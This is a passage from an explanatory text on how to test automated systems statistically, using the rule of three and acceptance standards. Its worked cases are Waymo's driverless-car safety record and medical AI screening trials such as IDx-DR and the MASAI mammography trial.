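Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

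p ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing an error rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 test cases without an error, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

If Utah's physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines, the true share of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000. If they also found none in the next 1,000, that upper limit would fall to 0.24%.

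These figures assume that the physicians notice every dangerous renewal. If they catch only 60%, they see errors at a rate of 0.6p, where p is the true rate, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. For 250 cases, that is 2% instead of 1.2%.

### Tests with some errors

When a test does find errors, the exact binomial bound takes the place of the rule of three. For x errors in n cases, it is the value of p at which the chance of seeing x or fewer errors is 5%:

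Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to x

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. Suppose a reviewer finds 2 errors in 250 cases, an observed rate of 0.8%. If the true rate were 2.5%, there would be a 0.18% chance of finding no errors, a 1.14% chance of finding one, and a 3.65% chance of finding two. These add up to 4.97%, so the upper bound is almost exactly 2.5%, about three times the observed rate.

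In the worked example on costs, running the system alone was cheapest when its error rate was below about 2.8%. A test of 250 cases would support that choice if it found at most two errors, because a third would raise the upper bound on the error rate to 3.1%.

Many good systems will also fail a small test. In this example, a system with a true error rate of 2% should run alone, but it would make two or fewer errors in 250 cases, and so pass, only 12% of the time. With 2,000 cases, the organisation could allow 43 errors, and the same system would pass about 70% of the time. The organisation should fix the number of cases in advance, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the bound looks low enough gives the system several chances to pass.

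### Rare and grave harm

Much more testing is necessary when the error is a death. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel for their driving record alone to show that they are safe. The paper compared the cars with US drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Treating each mile as a case, p is 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.0000000109. The equation for a clean test then gives

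n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death would mean starting again with a longer test. Paddock said in GlobalSpec's report on the study that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

Even a much safer car would probably fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human one, the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles would be 1.5, and the chance of no deaths would be 22%. Measuring a modest improvement takes even more driving. If the true rate were 20% below the human rate, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths over 5 billion miles and the cars about 43.6. That difference of 10.9 is only just larger than chance would explain.

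Less serious outcomes are far easier to test. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces the human rates that RAND used, and the rule of three turns them into distances:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars went on sale. Test driving can also kill people, as an Uber test drive did in 2018.

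### What weakens the calculation

Test cases often come in groups that tend to fail together. Suppose 3,000 test documents come from 100 suppliers, 30 from each, and every supplier uses its own layout. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within it. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 documents carry about as much information as 440 independent ones. If the test finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 0.7% instead of 0.1%. Running an agent five times on each of 600 tasks raises the same problem, because the 3,000 runs are not independent.

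The software may also change during the test. If the developer updates a model after 2,000 of the 3,000 cases, the organisation has only 1,000 error-free cases for the version it will use, and the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%. It can count the earlier cases only if it has good reason to think the update did not affect the errors in question.

Reusing test cases to choose settings can make a system seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a system on the same 300 cases, and each version has a true error rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of making no errors. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is 63%. The team would probably pick that version and conclude from the rule of three that its error rate was below 1%. To avoid this, testers use held-out cases, which nobody has used to build the system or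 choose its settings. A rule for sending some cases to people also needs to be tested on held-out cases.

Finally, the bound applies only to cases like those in the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes treating the failure rate on a standard set of test questions as a lower bound on the risk in use, then adding a safety margin for distribution shift, gaps in the test and unstable behaviour. The proposal is sensible, but choosing the size of the margin takes judgement, because it can't be calculated from the test results.

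### How Waymo decides to take the driver out

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now also operates in Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars run alone, although they can request information from a remote worker when a scene is confusing.

Waymo says it evaluates every new combination of software and hardware before release. It sets acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. It presents the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's safety case has to support the claim of "absence of unreasonable risk". UN and European Union rules for automated vehicles use the same idea of safety and take human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations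 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

Part of Waymo's evidence comes from collision-avoidance tests, in which the company compares its car with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. That driver is harder to beat than the average across all drivers, some of whom are drunk or reading a phone. Waymo's public summary doesn't give the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell from it how demanding the criteria are.

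Waymo's first million driverless miles were too few to show that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that human drivers would typically report to the police. The exact upper bound for two events is 6.3 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 4.06 given in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. That human rate comes from a later study of several cities. Waymo also relied on collision-avoidance tests and on reconstructions of fatal crashes.

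### The crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a driver. Waymo told Claims Journal that its cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) had found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the result barely changed as the mileage grew eightfold.

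Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
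| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo claims to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", as quoted in Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). That fits the figures for serious injury, but for all injury crashes the ratio is between five and six. The serious-injury count may also be slightly too low, because Waymo relies on police reports for it and marks a crash as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time.

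The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because US researchers estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this increase, which favors Waymo, the reduction would still be about 74%.

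A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the cars' age explains little of the gap. Whether a company's cars should have to be safer than the average driver or a careful one is a separate decision.

### Independent checks and criticism

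The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Their rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, and it uses mileage figures from Waymo.

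In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so the result there depends heavily on which outcome is measured.

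IIHS also criticised the national data because companies have to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors, and Waymo's good record is no evidence about their cars. Waymo replied that the study confirmed its earlier analyses, and the company supported stricter reporting for the whole industry.

A crash count can also miss dangerous driving that happens not to injure anyone, so a system with a low injury rate can still have a repeated fault that endangers children. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Its recall filing reported no collisions. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, began examining whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles, according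 to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's entry on the inquiry reports that most of the incidents occurred after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

Waymo's totals also combine many software versions. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that research on older safety features also pools products. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, so by the rule of three a new version would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show a lower rate. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to its June 2026 update, so they could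 cover that distance in less than four weeks if the software stayed the same.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo counts fatal crashes in its serious-injury category rather than reporting them separately. It says it has not yet driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly match Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate they used. With one death, it would be 1.75. That human rate is the wrong comparison for Waymo, because it covers all US roads, while Waymo's data cover surface streets in a few cities with little snow. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have prepared human crash rates for freeways, but the company has driven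 too few freeway miles to compare.

Results for a single city can look better than they are. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes involving serious injury or death, because it had none in 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have a 15% chance of having none.

The strongest reason to expect fewer deaths is the fall in serious injuries across all the cities. Waymo adds that its cars are designed to avoid leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drink-driving and distraction. Both points make a lower death rate likely, but neither measures it, and the software could still cause deaths in new ways.

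### Evidence from crashes, near misses and simulation

Deaths are too rare to count, so developers estimate the risk from more common events. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags would still keep many crashes from becoming fatal if a computer were driving. Estimating the risk of death from crashes assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to kill as a human driver's.

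The mix of crashes changes. In Waymo's data, injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. If rear-end crashes are less often fatal, deaths may have fallen by more than crashes did. But if a new fault mainly causes high-speed collisions with pedestrians, deaths could rise while total crashes fall.

Near misses are more frequent than crashes. One common measure is time to collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Counting near misses can expose a problem after thousands of miles instead of millions, but only if they lead to crashes about as often as they do for human drivers. A computer that reacts faster than a person may pass through small gaps safely, and one that fails to detect a pedestrian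 may record no near miss because it never brakes.

Simulation lets developers repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result holds only if the other road users would have behaved as they did in the simulation. The test also includes only crashes that people caused, so it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

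Researchers can estimate a driving system's crash rate by simulating ordinary traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about four crashes per thousand miles in about 6,000 simulated drives with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. That is roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The software received perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so the estimate leaves out crashes that begin with a sensor error. Without data from real roads, it is hard to tell how much of the high rate comes from poor driving software and how much from unrealistic traffic.

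A test built from chosen scenarios needs a rule for passing. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes failing a system at once if it breaks a fixed requirement. If it breaks none, testers weigh the likelihood and severity of its other failures against the risk they are willing to tolerate. The estimate of likelihood is only as good as the sample of scenarios, and it leaves out any situation that nobody thought to include.

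### Gradual release and safety cases

None of these methods removes the need to learn from actual use, so a developer can start small and expand as the evidence grows. If a driverless car were five times as deadly as a human driver, the expected number of deaths in its first million miles would be about 0.05, but a fleet covering 4 million miles a week would cause about 11 deaths in a year. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues call this gradual approach "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable. They propose a cautious statistical method for limiting the risk at each step. It combines the miles driven with the developers' earlier confidence, so it depends on whether that confidence was justified.

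A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims about particular hazards, and supports each with tests or analysis. Dividing the claim can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an accident happens only if a car misreads a scene and a remote worker then fails to correct it. Showing that each failure occurs less than 1% of the time takes about 300 test cases without that failure. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 cases without an accident.

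But scenes that are hard for a car may be hard for a person too. In the worst case, both fail on the same scenes and the combined failure rate is close to 1%, a hundred times the rate given in the safety case. The argument also fails if it omits a hazard.

A safety case that relies on remote workers needs evidence of how often they are wrong about the scenes that cars send them, as well as tests of the software. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The software had correctly requested help, so testing it alone would not have exposed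 the fault.

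## Setting the standard the system must meet

To turn test results into a decision, an organisation needs an acceptance standard, a rule for what counts as good enough. The standard can set a fixed minimum, such as detecting 85% of cases, regardless of how well people do the same task. It can require the system to be no worse than current practice, or to be better. Or it can limit the worst outcomes, for example by ruling out any system that does badly at even one clinic, however good its average is.

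### One result under four standards

In an invented example, an eye-screening system detects disease in 880 of 1,000 patients who have it, and doctors detect it in 890 of another 1,000. One hundred of the system's patients attend a clinic with an old camera, where the system detects disease in only 70.

| Standard | Rule | Result (approximate 95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Sensitivity above 85% | 88% (86% to 90%) | Pass |
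| No worse than current practice | At most 5 percentage points below doctors | 1 point below (3.8 below to 1.8 above) | Pass |
| Better than current practice | Above doctors | 1 point below (3.8 below to 1.8 above) | Fail |
| Limit on the worst outcomes | At least 80% at every clinic | 70% at one clinic (60% to 78%) | Fail |

Each standard suits a different situation. A region with no eye doctors might reasonably ask only for the fixed minimum, because its patients would otherwise go unscreened. A hospital that wants to replace good doctors needs to compare the system with them. If its doctors detected the disease in 950 of 1,000 patients who had it, the system would still pass the fixed minimum but would miss 70 more of those patients than the doctors did. Requiring a system to beat current practice makes sense if the system costs more or brings new risks, but is needlessly strict if its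 main benefit is saving doctors' time. A limit on the worst outcomes protects patients at the clinic with the old camera, because that clinic's poor results barely affect the average.

An organisation can also use its own costs to set a fixed minimum standard. In the worked example, review became cheaper at an error rate of 2.8%, so the organisation could require the upper bound on the system's error rate to be below that figure.

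### Why the standard comes before the results

A team that has already seen the results can often find a standard that its system passes. In the example above, the system is "no worse than doctors" with a margin of five percentage points but not with a margin of three, and either margin would look reasonable in a report. The team can also choose which outcome to report. Suppose a system is just bad enough to reject, and has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck on any one outcome. If the team measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever looks best, the system has a 12% chance of passing on at least one.

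A written standard should therefore specify the main outcome, the comparison group, the margin and the number of cases. It should also state how to count missing results, and whether the estimate alone or the whole confidence interval must meet the threshold. These last two details made a large difference in a trial that led to a system running alone.

### A fixed minimum: IDx-DR

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system, to check people with diabetes for retinopathy without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision and reports that IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

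IDx, the company that makes the system, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design and targets. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the images and results from the company until the data were final. Nobody analysed the results partway through.

Ten US primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy between January and July 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training, so the test was close to how the system was meant to be used. A professional photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of each patient's retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the system's answer, and their grades were used as the correct answers.

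The targets were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for "more than mild" disease, the level at which a patient needs an eye specialist. The system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it (87.4%) and ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

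The whole interval for specificity is above its target, but the interval for sensitivity begins more than three points below its target of 85%. The system still passed because the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The targets were the performance the researchers hoped to see. The same result would have failed a rule that required the whole sensitivity interval to be above 85%. Passing that rule with an observed sensitivity of 87.4% would have taken about 730 patients with the disease instead of 198.

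### What the trial left out

These figures cover 819 of the 892 people who completed the study. Of the other 73, 40 had no completed grade from the reading centre, and the system rejected the photographs of 33. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the target, but the lower end of the interval was still above 75%.

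The 33 people with rejected photographs included 10 who had the disease. If a clinic refers everyone whose photographs are rejected, those 10 see a specialist, but so do 23 people who did not need to. The clinic then refers 183 of 208 patients with the disease (88.0%) and clears 556 of 644 without it (86.3%). Both percentages still exceed the targets.

The trial also excluded people with blurred vision or other persistent symptoms, and anyone who had had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina, so its results don't show how well the system works for them. The 25 cases the system missed included 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, but none of the 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

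The FDA considered the consequences of the system's errors as well as the percentages. Its reasoning appears in its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed. Someone the system refers by mistake gets an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. If the disease could blind someone within a month, 87% sensitivity might not have been enough.

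The permission was correspondingly narrow, covering only adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only images from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The system's result is either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). If it gives no result, the clinic has to retest or refer the patient.

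### What later studies of IDx-DR found

Rejected photographs were a bigger problem in ordinary use. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* covers 1,350 patients screened between January 2021 and January 2023. The system rejected the images of 209 patients (15.5%), about four times the share in the trial. It cleared 795 of the others, and two retinal specialists agreed every time. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of wrong clearances is about 0.4%. However, the specialists judged the same photographs, so they could not have found disease outside the picture.

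*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compares the system with an ophthalmologist's examination of the eye. For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity 90.5% among patients with usable images. Both fell when the researchers included patients whose images were missing or unusable.

The definition of disease can affect a system's measured performance even more than the photographs do. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a test of IDx-DR in the Dutch Hoorn diabetes programme, where three retinal specialists graded the images by two sets of criteria. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 84% under the European criteria, compared with 68% and 86% under the international ones. The system would meet the original trial's targets under the European criteria but not under the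 international ones. A fixed minimum is therefore of little use unless the organisation also specifies the reference standard.

### No worse than current practice: the MASAI trial

A fixed minimum doesn't show whether a new method is better or worse than the one it replaces. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this practice directly with AI-supported screening to test whether AI could safely reduce the radiologists' work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) gives the final results.

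Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome in MASAI was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. A new method is non-inferior if it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, which was 20% in MASAI.

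There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. With a 20% margin, AI-supported screening would pass only if the entire 95% interval for the ratio was below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the screening passed narrowly, and it would have failed with a 15% margin, which sets the limit at 1.15.

At the control group's rate, 100,000 women would have 176 interval cancers. The margin allows up to 35 more. The trial's best estimate is 21 fewer, with a confidence interval from about 62 fewer to 32 more.

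Because this range includes zero, MASAI did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer of them in the AI group, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the methods were equally sensitive. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund also reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

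It can be hard to show non-inferiority with a small trial. If MASAI had recorded a quarter as many interval cancers and found the same ratio of 0.88, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.6, and the method would have failed the non-inferiority test despite looking slightly better than current practice. An organisation should base the margin on how much extra harm it would accept in return for the benefit, and should not widen it so that a trial with too few cases can pass.

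Losses can also accumulate when the standard is used repeatedly. Suppose a screening programme replaces its method three times, and each new method has a 20% higher rate of interval cancers than the one before. The final rate is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73 times the original. To prevent this, the programme can keep comparing new methods with the original one, and can also set a fixed minimum for performance.

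### What the MASAI result permits

A radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group. The trial therefore supports reducing human review from two readers to one for most women, but it doesn't support letting the software clear mammograms alone. If the software gave a low score to a mammogram with a visible cancer, the radiologist could still recall the woman, so the trial can't show how many of those cancers would have been missed without a radiologist.

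Gommers made a claim of about that strength when she said the results "potentially justify" using AI to ease radiologists' workloads (quoted in HealthDay, 2026). According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started introducing the method.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the scans the AI rated as high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers its screening had found. This may be an acceptable trade, but a calculation from old records can't show how radiologists would work under the new arrangement.

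### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in ordinary screening at 12 German sites, 260,739 of them in the AI group. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the AI software. Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so the study tested AI as an addition to existing review. The software tagged some scans as normal and alerted radiologists when they had cleared a scan it rated as highly suspicious.

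After adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Detection was better than under current practice, and recall was no worse.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and some recall women more readily than others. Before adjustment, recall was higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. After the researchers adjusted for which radiologists read each scan and for the AI's own prediction, recall was lower in the AI group. They also checked for remaining bias by running the same analysis with a pretend intervention, which had almost no effect on detection, as it should. That is reassuring, but a result that changes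 direction after adjustment deserves less confidence than a similar result from a randomised trial.

The type of cancer the radiologists found also matters. About 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, and treating them does harm. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.2 fewer to 1.0 more. A standard based on the number of cancers found can therefore favor a system that finds more cancers that did not need treatment. MASAI's standard avoids this problem by counting the cancers that screening missed.

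Eisemann and colleagues also simulated letting the software run alone on the 56.7% of scans that it tagged as normal. Detection remained 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall was 15% lower. The control group, whose radiologists worked without seeing the tags, gives an idea of how many cancers the software would miss. Those radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software would have cleared, or about 23 per 100,000. That rate is low enough to justify a trial, but in this study a human still read every woman's scans.

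### The UK trial

The UK is testing two ways to use one human reader instead of the current two. NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that recruitment for the trial, called EDITH, had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. Peter Johnson, NHS England's national clinical director for cancer, said a specialist would still see every scan.

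The trial's standards were already public. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), an entry in a clinical study registry, describes a plan to assign 660,000 women to three groups by the day of their clinic. In the control group, two experts read each mammogram. In the second group, one expert reads it first and the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI reads first and sends low-risk mammograms to one expert and high-risk ones to two. People make the final decision about cancer in every group.

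EDITH sets separate standards for cancer detection and recall. Detection must be better than in current practice, and the researchers count at least 1 more cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful increase. Recall must be no worse, with a margin of 2 extra recalls per 1,000.

The German results show how demanding those standards are. The German study found 1.0 fewer recalls per 1,000 women, with an interval from 2.6 fewer to 0.6 more, so it would pass on recall. It also found 1.0 more cancers per 1,000, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.7, which is clearly an improvement. But according to the registry entry, the trial will test whether the increase is at least 1 per 1,000. If the whole interval has to be above 1, the German result fails.

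EDITH's researchers have also planned for mammograms that software can't read, such as some of those from women with breast implants. Two experts will read these in every group, and the women will still be counted in their assigned group. The result will therefore describe the service as women would experience it, whereas IDx-DR's main figures left out people whose photographs had failed. However, the first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so a good early result on detection would not answer MASAI's main question for the UK.

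### A vendor's limit on the worst outcomes

Covidence sells software for systematic reviews, in which researchers collect and assess all the studies on a question. Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* describes a matrix that the company uses to decide whether to release an AI feature. The company rates the impact of an error as none, moderate or catastrophic, and rates human oversight by whether the reviewer makes every decision, accepts or rejects the AI's suggestions, or audits the AI's decisions afterwards. The worse the possible error and the weaker the oversight, the better the model has to perform.

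The company gives two examples. Recall here means the share of relevant items the software finds, and precision means the share of its suggestions that are right.

| | Suggesting who sponsored a study | Excluding irrelevant studies automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an error | Moderate | Catastrophic |
| Oversight | Reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion | Reviewer audits the exclusions |
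| Required performance | Medium: 80–85% precision and recall | Very high: 98% recall |
| Result | 92.2% precision, 100% recall | 98.6% recall on average, from 65.7% to 100% |
| Decision | Released | Withheld |

The exclusion feature's average performance met the standard. But at 65.7% recall, a review with 30 relevant studies would miss about ten of them and could reach the wrong conclusions, so withholding the feature was sensible.

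The matrix uses words, so the numbers must come from somewhere else. Covidence took the range for sponsorship from published research methods and the 98% from a survey of its users. Covidence gives no minimum for a single review, so its refusal depended on judgement after it had seen the results. A vendor could use the same freedom to release a feature it wanted to sell. An organisation borrowing the matrix could set a minimum, such as "no review below 95%", before it runs the test.

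### Who chooses, and whose errors count

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* finds no universally accepted threshold for sensitivity and specificity in AI eye screening, and notes that acceptable levels depend partly on how common the disease is.

In the IDx-DR trial, which deliberately recruited high-risk patients, 173 of the 238 people with a positive result (73%) had the disease. At a clinic where only 5% of patients have it, a system with 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 44 ill people and 95 healthy ones in every 1,000, so about 31% of its positive results would be right. If the nearest specialist is a day's journey away, the clinic may want a higher minimum specificity than the FDA's.

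The people who choose a standard rarely face all of its consequences. A developer gains from a low minimum. A health service short of radiologists gains from a wide margin, and LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* reports that more than a fifth of the UK's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. Women who are recalled needlessly go through anxiety and extra tests. EDITH's researchers consulted patient and public representatives on the recall margin, which gives some say to the people who could be recalled needlessly. Patients can't judge every statistical detail, but they are well placed to say how many false alarms they would accept for one more cancer found.

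Whether the standard applies to the average or to each group also determines whether poor results in one group can make the system fail. In the German study, recall fell by 2.5% overall, with an interval from −6.5% to +1.7%. Among women aged 60 to 69 it rose by 4.1%, with an interval from −3.6% to +11.9%. If the standard required the whole interval to stay below a 10% increase, the system would pass on average but fail for the older women. The failure would mean that the study had too little data on these women to rule out harm, not that AI had harmed them. Applying a strict limit to every group therefore requires a much larger test, or wider margins for small groups.

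Missing results can also hide differences between groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on IDx-DR's accuracy among the people they could analyse. But their participant table shows that about 13% of Black participants had no analysable result, compared with 6% of white participants. They report no significant difference by race between the people they analysed and those they could not, yet chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Some of these people lacked a grade from the reading centre, so the system did not cause the whole gap. A standard for each group should still cover both how many people get an answer and how often the answer is right.

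### Should machines have to do better than people?

One argument for holding an AI system to a higher standard than doctors is that a faulty system can repeat the same error at every site, while doctors' errors vary. People can also question a doctor about a decision, and they may reasonably want more proof that a system works before giving that up.

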